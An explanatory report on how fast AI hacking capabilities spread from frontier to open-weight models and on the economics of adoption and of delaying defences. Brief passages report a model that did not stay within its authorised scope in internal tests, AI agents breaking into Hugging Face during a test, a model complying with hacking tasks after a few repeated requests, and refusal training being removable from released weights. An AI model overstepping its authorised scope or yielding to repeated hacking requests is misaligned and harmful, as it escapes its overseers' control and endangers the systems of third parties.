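AISI estimates that the lag behind the best models in hacking is four to seven months. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February on 70 short tasks, at every level of difficulty. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it did only about as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long task. DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged further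 in the main simulated attack, where it did worse than a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released.

For most of 2025, AISI measured a lag of six to ten months between closed and open-weight models, and the gap in hacking seems to have narrowed since. But AISI cautions that the narrower gap does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in two closed models in April 2026. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch estimated that the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

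The table converts the lag from months into doublings of the time horizon, because the size of the capability gap depends on how fast capabilities grow. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for hacking tasks since 2024. The other two doubling times in the table come from general software tasks.

| Lag | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.7 months |
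|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 7 months | 2.4 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| 9 months | 3.1 | 2.25 | 1.6 |

By most of these figures, open-weight models are between half a doubling and two and a half doublings behind. If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, frontier models can handle tasks twice as long as the best open-weight model can. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also puts GLM-5, an earlier model in the series, 5.7 months behind on hacking tasks, which is exactly one doubling.

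The lag in months and the lag in doublings can move in opposite directions. If frontier progress doubled in speed and open-weight developers stayed four months behind, their models would fall further behind in ability. Defenders would still have only four months, and they would face a larger jump in capability at the end of them.

### Why developers release

Developers could slow the spread of capabilities by holding their models back. A simple game shows why they may not, even if all of them would prefer that everyone wait. Two developers, A and B, have each finished a powerful model. If both delay, each earns 10. If only one releases, it takes customers worth 4 from the other. Each release also reduces both developers' earnings by 3, for instance because misuse damages public trust in the whole industry. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

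| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A delays** | A 10, B 10 | A 3, B 11 |
| **A releases** | A 11, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

If B waits, A earns 11 by releasing and 10 by waiting. If B releases, A earns 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. Releasing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both release and earn 4 each, though each would have earned 10 if both had waited.

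Each developer does better to release because the customers are worth more to it (4) than its share of the damage from its own release (3). If that share rose to 5, for example after an embarrassing accident, each developer would do better to wait. The same would happen if a liability law made a developer also pay for the harm its release did to its rival, because its total loss from a release would then be 6.

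Several developers restricted or withheld models in 2026. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That decision shows that competition does not always force a release.

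The game can explain restricted releases if they are added as a third option. Suppose a restricted release attracts customers worth 3 instead of 4, but costs each developer only 1 instead of 3. A developer then gains 2 over waiting with a restricted release, but only 1 with a full release. Both developers choose restriction out of self-interest and earn 8 each. Restricted releases are therefore weak evidence that companies will put safety first when it costs them more. Epoch notes that companies also withhold models for commercial and competitive reasons.

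When leading companies withhold a capability, they only delay its spread, because it becomes generally available as soon as one developer that has it publishes it. If ten developers have it and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding it, the chance that all ten do is 35%. A developer with few paying customers has less to lose by giving its model away, and may gain users and attention.

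According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's licence for the model requires some companies with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue to pass a security review before using it commercially. For nearly everyone else it works like an ordinary permissive licence, and it is unlikely to deter criminals.

AISI explains that publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. A company that runs its own model can monitor use, ban customers, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with copies that people have already downloaded. Someone with the weights can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Even that training barely hindered AISI's tests, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and complied after being asked again a few times.

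### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, defenders know what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

Toner proposes the idea as an alternative to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. Her example of nonproliferation is a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models. She agrees that AI may soon help people attack power grids or make biological weapons, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. She is open to each of the three measures as part of a broader plan, but objects to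 nonproliferation as the goal.

The objection rests on the falling cost of training a model with a given capability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a government can follow them by watching a few enormous computing centres. To suppress a fixed capability, it would have to watch ever smaller ones. In the earlier example, capability X costs $100 million to train in year 1 and about $100,000 in year 6, so inspectors would have to find training runs a thousand times smaller. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large plot of land was a suspect because of the traces in the soil. She expects this kind of enforcement to become steadily more intrusive and less effective.

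She proposes using the buffer to strengthen defences instead, for example by helping power and water operators secure their systems, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Many of these measures don't require AI, and most would be useful even if the feared attack never came.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, which Toner supports as long as the aim is to gain time. Defenders can also lengthen it by forecasting a dangerous capability before any model has it, so that they can start earlier. Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI's tests suggested its models were close to having that capability.

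She concedes that the buffer may be too short, and the measured lags support that concern. Suppose it takes 18 months to secure a country's hospitals against a new kind of attack, and a free model can carry out the attack four to seven months after the first closed model can. The work then has to start 11 to 14 months before any model has the capability. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best models at that point can only complete tasks a seventh to an eleventh as long as the attack, so defenders would have to spend money on a danger that nobody could yet demonstrate.

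Restrictions look more useful as a delay than as a permanent solution. If chip controls and defences against distillation stretched the lag from four months to nine, hospitals would gain five months, which is worthwhile but well short of the 18 months they need. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro gives no sign so far that the lag is growing.

There could also be no buffer if, as Toner mentions, someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She does not think adaptation would work well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with that kind of threat.

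Defence may also be slower than attack, though supporters of open models disagree. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems during a test in July 2026. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls Delangue's claim overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

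An experiment by Epoch supports Papadatos on one point. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the fix is public before users receive the update. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. The defenders had already repaired these flaws, so the danger came from the time it took to deliver the updates, which a better AI for finding flaws would not have shortened.

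Large developers also keep an advantage after the buffer ends, because their models stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues suggest using these models to find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them, or running many more copies than an attacker can afford. This should work best in computer security, where a defender can repair a flaw once it is known. In biology, a stronger model may be unable to find a cure for a poison that a weaker one designed. For capabilities like that, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting access early. A temporary restriction is compatible with Toner's view, but it improves safety only if someone uses the time to build a defence that works without a cure, such as protective equipment.

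## Why firms adopt new technology slowly

Firms can take years to start using a capability that anyone can buy or download, and until they do, it changes little in the economy. The classic study of this delay is about hybrid corn, which American seed companies began selling in the early 1930s and which yielded 15 to 20% more than the varieties farmers already grew. Farmers in parts of Iowa had planted a tenth of their corn acreage with hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama reached a tenth only after 1948.

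In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the adoption figures for each state and district, summarizing each area's history in three numbers: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and the level at which it stopped. The curves fit closely, with R² values of 0.98 and above according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*. But adoption was nearly complete in most areas by then, and a close fit to past data doesn't make an S-curve a good forecast.

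### Profit and the timing of adoption

In a later account for scientists, Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced all three numbers largely to profit.

The date when farmers in a region began planting hybrid corn depended mainly on the seed companies. A hybrid that thrives in Iowa may fail in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each locality, and companies went first to the places where they could sell the most seed. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Much of southern farmers' apparent slowness was therefore time spent waiting for seed that suited their land.

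Once hybrid corn seed was on sale, the speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. A yield advantage of 15 to 20% adds 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre on land that produces 50 bushels, but only 3 or 4 on land that produces 20. In the fastest areas, around Iowa, the hybrid share of corn acreage rose from 12% to 88% in about four years. In some slower areas, the same rise took about eight years. Griliches adds that when harvests vary anyway, farmers notice a large difference sooner than a small one. Almost no farmers planted all their corn with hybrids the first time they tried them.

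Profit also helps to explain why adoption levelled off at different shares in different places. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid. In western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where yields were low and erratic, the share had settled at 30 to 60%, because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

Sociologists had explained the same history by farmers' education, personality and social standing. Griliches found that measures of living standards did not explain the differences between states, though he thought such traits might well determine which farmers within a state adopted first. He also conceded that poor farmers usually had poor corn land, which makes it hard to separate the effect of farmers' traits from that of their land.

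### The Bass model

A logistic curve describes the pace of adoption but doesn't distinguish people who adopt on their own judgement from those who follow others. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a model that does. If F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The second bracket is the share who have not yet adopted, and the first is the rate at which they adopt. The constant p covers people who adopt independently, for example because of an advertisement, and qF covers those who follow existing users, whose influence grows with their number. If p is zero, the equation becomes the logistic curve that Griliches used.

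With p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 a year, adoption goes like this:

| Years since launch | Share of eventual users | Current pace, percentage points a year | Part of the pace due to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | none |
| 2 | 3% | 2.1 | 55% |
| 5 | 14% | 5.7 | 85% |
| 10 | 59% | 10.1 | 96% |

Adoption is fastest after nine years. After two years, 3% of eventual users have the original version, and a capability that doubled every four months would have grown 64-fold.

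Small changes in p have large effects because later adopters imitate early ones. Doubling p to 0.02 raises the share that has adopted after five years from 14% to 25%. The model also assumes the product stays the same. Griliches expected better hybrids to raise the ceiling on adoption. AI tools change far more often than seed, so constants estimated from AI's first years may not hold for long.

### Redesigning the factory

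Both models measure how many firms have adopted a technology, but a firm that has bought it may still be years from benefiting. The economic historian Paul David (1990) illustrated this delay with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. New York and London had power stations by the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

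Factories adopted electricity slowly partly because of the shape of their buildings. According to the History News Network, a steam-powered factory ran from one huge engine. The machines stood on several floors around it, and belts drove them all at the same speed. At first, owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine but kept the belts, which saved little. According to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, the large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive that began to spread in the 1920s. Owners could then lay out the floor to suit the flow of work.

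Making full use of electric motors meant a new factory building, and the old one usually still worked. David attributes the delay largely to the unprofitability of replacing serviceable factories, so the pace of adoption depended as much on how long existing factories would last as on the quality of the motors. Some economists doubted that computers would follow the same path. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison with further evidence. Software often requires new procedures rather than a new building, and those also take time.

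The work of adopting a new technology also distorts economic statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) starts from the fact that firms must invest in new processes, skills and business models before they benefit from a technology like AI, and that national accounts mostly miss this investment.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. If all 100 later make 110 units with the new procedures, measured productivity jumps by 22%. That overstates the improvement, because the redesign work was never counted as investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs over time, roughly like a letter J.

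Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that, after adjusting for the effect of computer hardware and software, American productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The official figures therefore understated annual growth by about 0.3 percentage points between those dates. In 2018 they found that AI's effect on the productivity figures was small but growing.

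Given the J-curve, flat productivity does not prove that a technology is useless. But the curve is not evidence that gains are coming, because a firm that wastes its money on AI shows the same early dip.

### How many firms use AI

The most representative US figures come from a Census Bureau survey of employers. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". According to Poleg, the bureau widened the question on 17 November to cover the use of AI in any business function, which includes tasks such as drafting emails.

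Most of the apparent jump in firms' AI use when the two series are joined is probably due to the new question wording. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that actual use by the end of June matched this. By December, the share under the new question was at least 17%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that adoption under the old question had been growing by 68% a year. At that pace, 9% in June would have become about 11% by the end of November.

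Growth of 68% a year is still fast, but it means doubling every 16 months, about four times as long as recent doubling times for the length of tasks that AI models can complete.

From December 2025 to May 2026, the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, it was 37%. Griliches found a similar pattern among farms, where those with more acres of corn gained more from switching to hybrid seed. A large firm can likewise apply what it learns about using AI to more work, although it also has more specialists and money.

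The overall share of firms using AI understates how many people work at such firms, because most firms are small. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which uses a special supplement to the same survey, reports that 18% of firms use AI and that these firms account for 32% of employment. But 57% of the firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions.

Surveys of individuals give higher figures. According to Allen, about 41% of people reported using generative AI for work by November 2025. This figure doesn't measure how much they use it. A study from August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

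Consultants report the highest rates of AI use. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said that their organisation regularly used AI, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*. The survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue (IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*). This sample is a poor guide to the average firm, but it can show how large companies are changing.

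*The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's report on the survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at these large organisations were scaling AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. ICTbusiness notes in its account of the report that the financial effect on whole companies still lags behind adoption. This lag fits the history of the dynamo, but it would also fit a technology that mostly disappoints, and one survey isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

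### More code, few more products

Programmers took up AI quickly, which makes software a good place to look for the delay inside firms. *Agentic Much* (2026) examined 128,018 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimated that 22 to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026, about a year after such tools began to spread. In the Bass example, adoption after one year is about 1%.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied what programmers then produced. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Comparing with people at the same date would have been misleading, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately. For developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, output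 changed as follows:

| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The increase shrinks at nearly every step towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that remains, such as reviewing the code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with equal weight on each for illustration, the formula is

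output = (½ · a⁻³ + ½ · h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here a is what AI produces and h is human effort, and both start at 1. If h stays fixed, doubling a raises output by 21%, and raising a without limit raises output by no more than 26%. Output can rise further only if people also do more or AI takes over their part.

More new apps were released after mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues checked. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need time to find good ones. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

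The developers chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on recent activity and by running the same test on tools without AI. Even if this bias inflated the figure for code, it would not obviously explain why the effect shrinks so much between writing code and releasing it.

### The case that slow adoption leaves time

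In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a general argument from this history. They compare AI with electricity, so a "normal" technology can still be important. They distinguish four processes, each with its own speed limit: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through society. Even if methods improve very quickly, they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

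"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. It cites a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting who will commit a crime, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals also have good reason to move slowly. The paper describes a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

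"AI as Normal Technology" argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when people deploy it. On this view, firms, regulators and courts have many chances to intervene before a new capability takes effect, so the speed of capability growth matters less. The newsletter of the same name warns against assuming that people use a capability just because it is available. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

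Use of reasoning models rose sharply after GPT-5 introduced automatic model selection. People had been slow to use them because they ignored the menu for choosing a model, and OpenAI could remove that obstacle with one product update. Hospital procedures are much harder to change, so slow adoption is a more dependable safeguard in hospitals than in chatbots.

For jobs and productivity, the evidence mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Fewer than a quarter of American firms use AI, most of those use it narrowly, and a large increase in code has produced a small increase in software. Even oliviahelens, who criticises their view in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but objects that a gradual start doesn't make AI like earlier technologies.

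### Late warnings and misuse

Slow adoption also delays the evidence that could warn governments about AI. Employment and productivity figures reflect capabilities that appeared years earlier, because products, procedures and statistics each add a delay. If firms later remove several of these obstacles at once, they will adopt the capabilities of that time, which may be far greater. Demirer and colleagues' results illustrate the lag. Someone who counted only releases would have seen a 30% rise and missed most of the change in what the tools could do. There is no sign in the data so far of a sudden catch-up across the economy, so that possibility remains a conjecture.

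AI companies may be an exception to slow adoption, since a laboratory can use its own model for research without waiting for customers to change anything. In *Import AI 443*, Clark (2026) summarises a workshop on automating AI research, where participants concluded that faster progress from such automation would make it harder for executives, policymakers and the public to notice new capabilities and intervene. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees. These views are judgements rather than measurements. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI self-improvement is close or would overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, but acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

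Adoption figures are even less informative about misuse. A criminal who uses AI to find a security flaw doesn't have to redesign a factory, retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. A better indicator is how soon criminals can get a capable model, which for hacking is months after leading developers have one. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents didn't depend on adoption by outside firms either.

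Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop criminals mainly with defences outside the AI model, such as email filters, security checks on software and screening of orders for biological materials, rather than relying on slow adoption. They consider a model's refusals too easy to get around, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it is for marketing or fraud. They also expect AI to help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do.

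Many of the organisations that must defend against AI-enabled attacks are hospitals, utilities and small firms, which adopt new technology slowly. An attacker needs only one person who can use a new tool, while a hospital has to find the budget, train staff and replace old equipment that still works. Slow adoption may give workers years to adjust to automation, but it delays society's response when safety depends on potential victims adopting something first.

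## When waiting for more evidence pays, and for whom

A hospital that puts off an expensive new defence may be neglecting its patients, but it may also be making a good decision, because if the threat turns out to be imaginary, it will have saved the whole cost. Economists call the benefit of keeping a decision open the "option value of waiting". They developed the theory mainly for investments such as factories and canals.

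McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, ask when a government should dig a canal through Everglades National Park. They conclude that it should dig only if the benefits exceed the costs, including the lost recreation, by some margin, because it can still dig later if it waits but cannot restore the park once it has dug. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, it would dig as soon as the benefits exceeded the costs.

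*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the expected profit is $386 in present value, even though it loses the first year's sales. The option to wait is therefore worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, so the theory does not justify postponing cheap measures.

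McDonald and Siegel also calculated how large the margin should be. If a project costs F and its value V changes randomly over time, the best moment to invest is when V reaches

V* = F · ε / (ε − 1), where ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

Here α is the expected yearly growth of V, σ² is the variance of its yearly changes, r is the interest rate and ε is the root above 1. With α = 0 and both σ² and r at 0.02, ε is 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If V is expected to shrink by 5% a year, the required value falls to about 1.2 times the cost. A yearly chance that the opportunity disappears works like a higher interest rate, and a 3% chance lowers the required value from 2 times the cost to 1.56 times. Avinash Dixit and Pindyck later wrote a book on the theory.

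### When waiting stops paying

A smaller model is enough for a threat that may not be real. Acting now costs C. Waiting one period reveals whether the threat is real, which has probability p. If it is, the decision-maker pays C after all and also suffers extra harm D from the delay. If it isn't, waiting has cost nothing. Waiting is better on average when

p(C + D) < C, or equivalently D < C(1 − p)/p

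With C = 10 and p = 0.3, waiting has a lower average cost than acting as long as D is below 23.3. At D = 5, for example, waiting costs 4.5 on average, compared with 10 for acting.

If D starts at 5 and doubles every period, a government that first faces the choice in one of the first three periods, when D is 5, 10 or 20, should wait. In the fourth period D is 40, and waiting costs 15 on average while acting still costs 10. A government that first faces the choice then should act, even though the evidence for the threat is no stronger than it was in the first period.

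Disagreement about the probability has a limited effect on how long waiting is justified. A sceptic who puts p at 10% instead of 30% would wait as long as D is at most 90, a limit nearly four times as high. But because D doubles every period, the higher limit justifies waiting for only two more periods.

### When the evidence comes slowly

One period rarely settles anything. Evidence usually builds up bit by bit, as it does when each day's case count narrows the estimate of a growth rate. Suppose instead that each period settles the question with probability s and otherwise reveals nothing. A decision-maker who is still in the dark after waiting must choose again, with a larger D. Waiting then pays only while

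D < s · C(1 − p)/p

| Chance that a period settles the question | D = 5 | D = 10 | D = 20 | D = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | wait | wait | wait | act |
| 1 in 2 | wait | wait | act | act |
| 1 in 4 | wait | act | act | act |
| 1 in 5 | act | act | act | act |

Each halving of s brings the deadline forward by one doubling time. In the bottom row, the threat is probably not real, but the government should still act at once because it would learn too little by waiting.

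*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar result for climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast tipping risks favour early action.

It therefore matters which question people are waiting to answer. If they insist on knowing the ceiling before acting, s stays close to zero until much of the growth has happened.

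Decision-makers can also pay for research to get an answer sooner. At D = 5, waiting saves an average of 5.5 compared with acting at once if the answer is certain to arrive within a period, but only 2.25 if the chance is one in two. Research that guaranteed an answer would therefore be worth up to 3.25, about a third of the cost of acting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) argues that firms adopting AI can also learn from a small trial, which shows them how the technology works in their own organisation and lets them decide later about full deployment. The trial also builds skill that they would not gain by merely waiting.

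*Pilot Early, Commit Late* also repeats a warning from earlier research that not every delay is a real option. For a delay to be one, the decision-maker must have a credible right to act later, a limit on possible losses and a genuine decision to make when the time comes. A growing threat can remove the limit on losses, and a government with nobody studying the threat is likely to have no genuine decision to make later.

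### Adding the response lag

In the small model, action works immediately. If it takes effect only after a lag, waiting one period adds a period of harm at the end of the lag, when the harm per period is larger. With D starting at 5 and a lag of two periods, waiting in the first period adds harm of 20 instead of 5, which is still just below the limit of 23.3. With a lag of three periods it adds 40, so the government should act immediately. The harm during the lag doesn't affect the choice, because it happens either way.

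This leaves slow institutions little time to wait for more evidence. If the doubling time is four months, a one-year lag uses up all three doubling periods in which waiting would otherwise have been right.

The model also treats C as fixed, though the response may cost more as the problem grows. It uses averages, which understate the case for acting early if nobody could recover from the worst outcome. But it also leaves out the chance that growth slows by itself or that a cheaper remedy appears, both of which favour waiting. Finally, it assumes that a single decision-maker bears all the costs and all the harm.

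### Why each actor waits longer than the group should

Suppose ten firms share the harm equally, and any one of them can remove the threat for everyone by paying 10. Each firm compares that cost with its own tenth of the harm. In general, with n actors, each prefers to wait while

D < n · C(1 − p)/p

With ten firms, a firm that considers only its own interest waits until the total harm, D, passes 233, although the firms as a group should act once it passes 23.3. If D doubles repeatedly from 5, the firm acts at 320 instead of 40. The delay is log₂ n doublings, or about 3.3 for ten firms. If D doubles every four months, that is about 13 months, even though every firm understands the threat and calculates correctly.

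A firm's best timing differs from the group's when it pays the whole cost and others share the benefit. If the ten firms split the cost, each pays 1 to prevent a tenth of the harm, and the two timings match. They also match if each firm can protect only itself and its delay harms nobody else. A bank that guards its own money against fraud has about the right incentive, but a software company whose insecure product exposes thousands of customers does not.

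Competition has the opposite effect on risky products and may lead firms to launch them too early, as in the release game between two AI developers. Mason and Weeds (2003) find that a first-mover advantage can reduce or even eliminate the option value of waiting. A company that waits too long to pay for precautions can therefore also release its products too early.

### Waiting to learn from what others do

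People may also wait because others know something they don't. The economists Christophe Chamley and Douglas Gale described this in 1994 with a model of firms in a recession, which Ohio State University's lecture notes *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* explain. Some firms discover an investment opportunity, and the more that do, the better the economy is likely to be. Each firm knows only about its own opportunity but can see who invests. A firm that waits can learn from the others' decisions, but its profits arrive later, and if every firm waits, none of them learns anything.

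The same reasoning applies to precautions. Suppose two hospitals are watching for a new kind of cyberattack that has a 50% chance of being real. Each hospital has a 70% chance of noticing a suspicious sign if the attack is real and a 30% chance if it is not. A precaution costs 6 and saves 10 if the attack is real. Postponing it by one period reduces the net gain by a tenth.

A hospital that notices a sign puts the probability of danger at 70% and expects to gain 1 by acting. If it knew the other hospital had noticed a sign too, it would put the probability at 84% and expect to gain 2.4. If it knew the other had noticed nothing, it would put the probability at 50% and expect to lose 1 by acting.

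Each hospital would prefer to wait and watch if it were sure that the other would act on a sign, but would gain nothing by watching if it were sure that the other would wait. In equilibrium, a hospital that has noticed a sign acts at once with about 78% probability. When both have noticed one, there is therefore about a 5% chance that both wait. Each then takes the other's inaction as evidence of safety and gives up on the precaution, although the two signs together clearly justify it.

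On average, the hospitals do no better than if they couldn't observe each other at all, because what they lose by delaying cancels out what they gain by learning. Chamley and Gale proved this for their model in general. They also found that in a large group almost nobody invests at first, and then investment either surges or collapses. If a large group loses very little by waiting, it may invest too little but never too much. A long quiet period can therefore end suddenly without any new evidence from outside.

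These results depend on the assumptions that actors cannot tell each other what they know and that one actor's decision doesn't change another's payoff. If the hospitals reported suspicious signs to a shared office, they would have no reason to wait and watch. The model also leaves out embarrassment and blind imitation, so delay can arise even among people who don't care what others think of them.

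### Waiting for someone else to pay

More information doesn't help when everyone already agrees that something must be done. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1989) argue that governments keep running large deficits long after it has become clear that the deficits must end because rival groups disagree about who should pay the higher taxes. Each group holds out in the hope that another will give in. Alesina and Drazen borrow the idea of a war of attrition from biology, where two animals fight over a prize until one gives up.

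At each moment, a group compares the cost of holding out a little longer with the amount it would save if its opponent gave in during that time, multiplied by the chance of that happening. Suppose two groups must raise 100 in taxes, and the one that gives in pays 80 while the other pays 20, so winning saves 60. If holding out for another month costs a group 3, it will do so as long as it sees at least a 5% chance that the other gives in that month. As time passes without a concession, each group learns that its opponent is tougher than it had hoped. Eventually the group that suffers more from the delay concedes.

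The delay depends on three assumptions: holding out hurts both groups, the group that concedes pays more of the taxes, and neither group knows how much the delay hurts the other. If the groups had to share the taxes equally, they would settle immediately. If everyone knew which group suffered more, that group would concede at once. Alesina and Drazen find that a more unequal burden lengthens the expected delay. Relief can also prolong the standoff. For example, linking wages to prices makes inflation easier to live with, so the groups have less reason to settle.

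A growing problem doesn't necessarily make groups agree sooner. In the basic model, government debt grows while the groups wait, which makes holding out more painful. But the taxes that the winner avoids grow in the same proportion, so the groups have no more reason to concede than before. Further growth pushes them to concede sooner only if the pain rises faster than the debt.

Alesina and Drazen support their explanation with historical cases. After the First World War, parties in France, Germany and Italy agreed that deficits had to shrink but fought over whom to tax. In Britain, where the Conservatives dominated, the government stabilized its finances quickly. Raymond Poincaré's programme, which succeeded in France in 1926, closely resembled one he had proposed in 1924. That similarity is easier to explain if the parties were holding out against each other than if they were searching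 for a good plan. Alesina and Drazen selected these examples, and they acknowledge that no single model explains every delay.

They expect similar contests over any policy whose costs fall very unevenly. Protecting hospitals from AI-enabled attacks could be such a policy, because software companies, hospitals and taxpayers can all agree that the work is necessary while each hopes another will pay. An agreement to share the cost might end that dispute, but further study of the threat would not.

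### Which is harder to undo

The theory of investment favours waiting because investors can't get their money back. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental policy involves two opposing kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs filters can't recover their cost if the pollution proves harmless, which favours waiting. But pollution may cause permanent damage, which favours acting early.

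The small model can include both. Let k be the share of the cost that a government recovers if it withdraws an unnecessary measure, and let m be the share of the harm that it can repair later at no cost. Waiting then pays while

p(1 − m)D < (1 − p)(1 − k)C

With p = 0.3 and C = 10 as before, suppose that the government can recover 80% of the cost but can't repair the harm. Waiting is better only while D is below 4.7, so the government should act in the first period, when D is 5. If it can instead repair 80% of the harm but can't recover the cost, it should wait until the sixth period, when D passes 117. That is five doublings later, for the same threat with the same probability.

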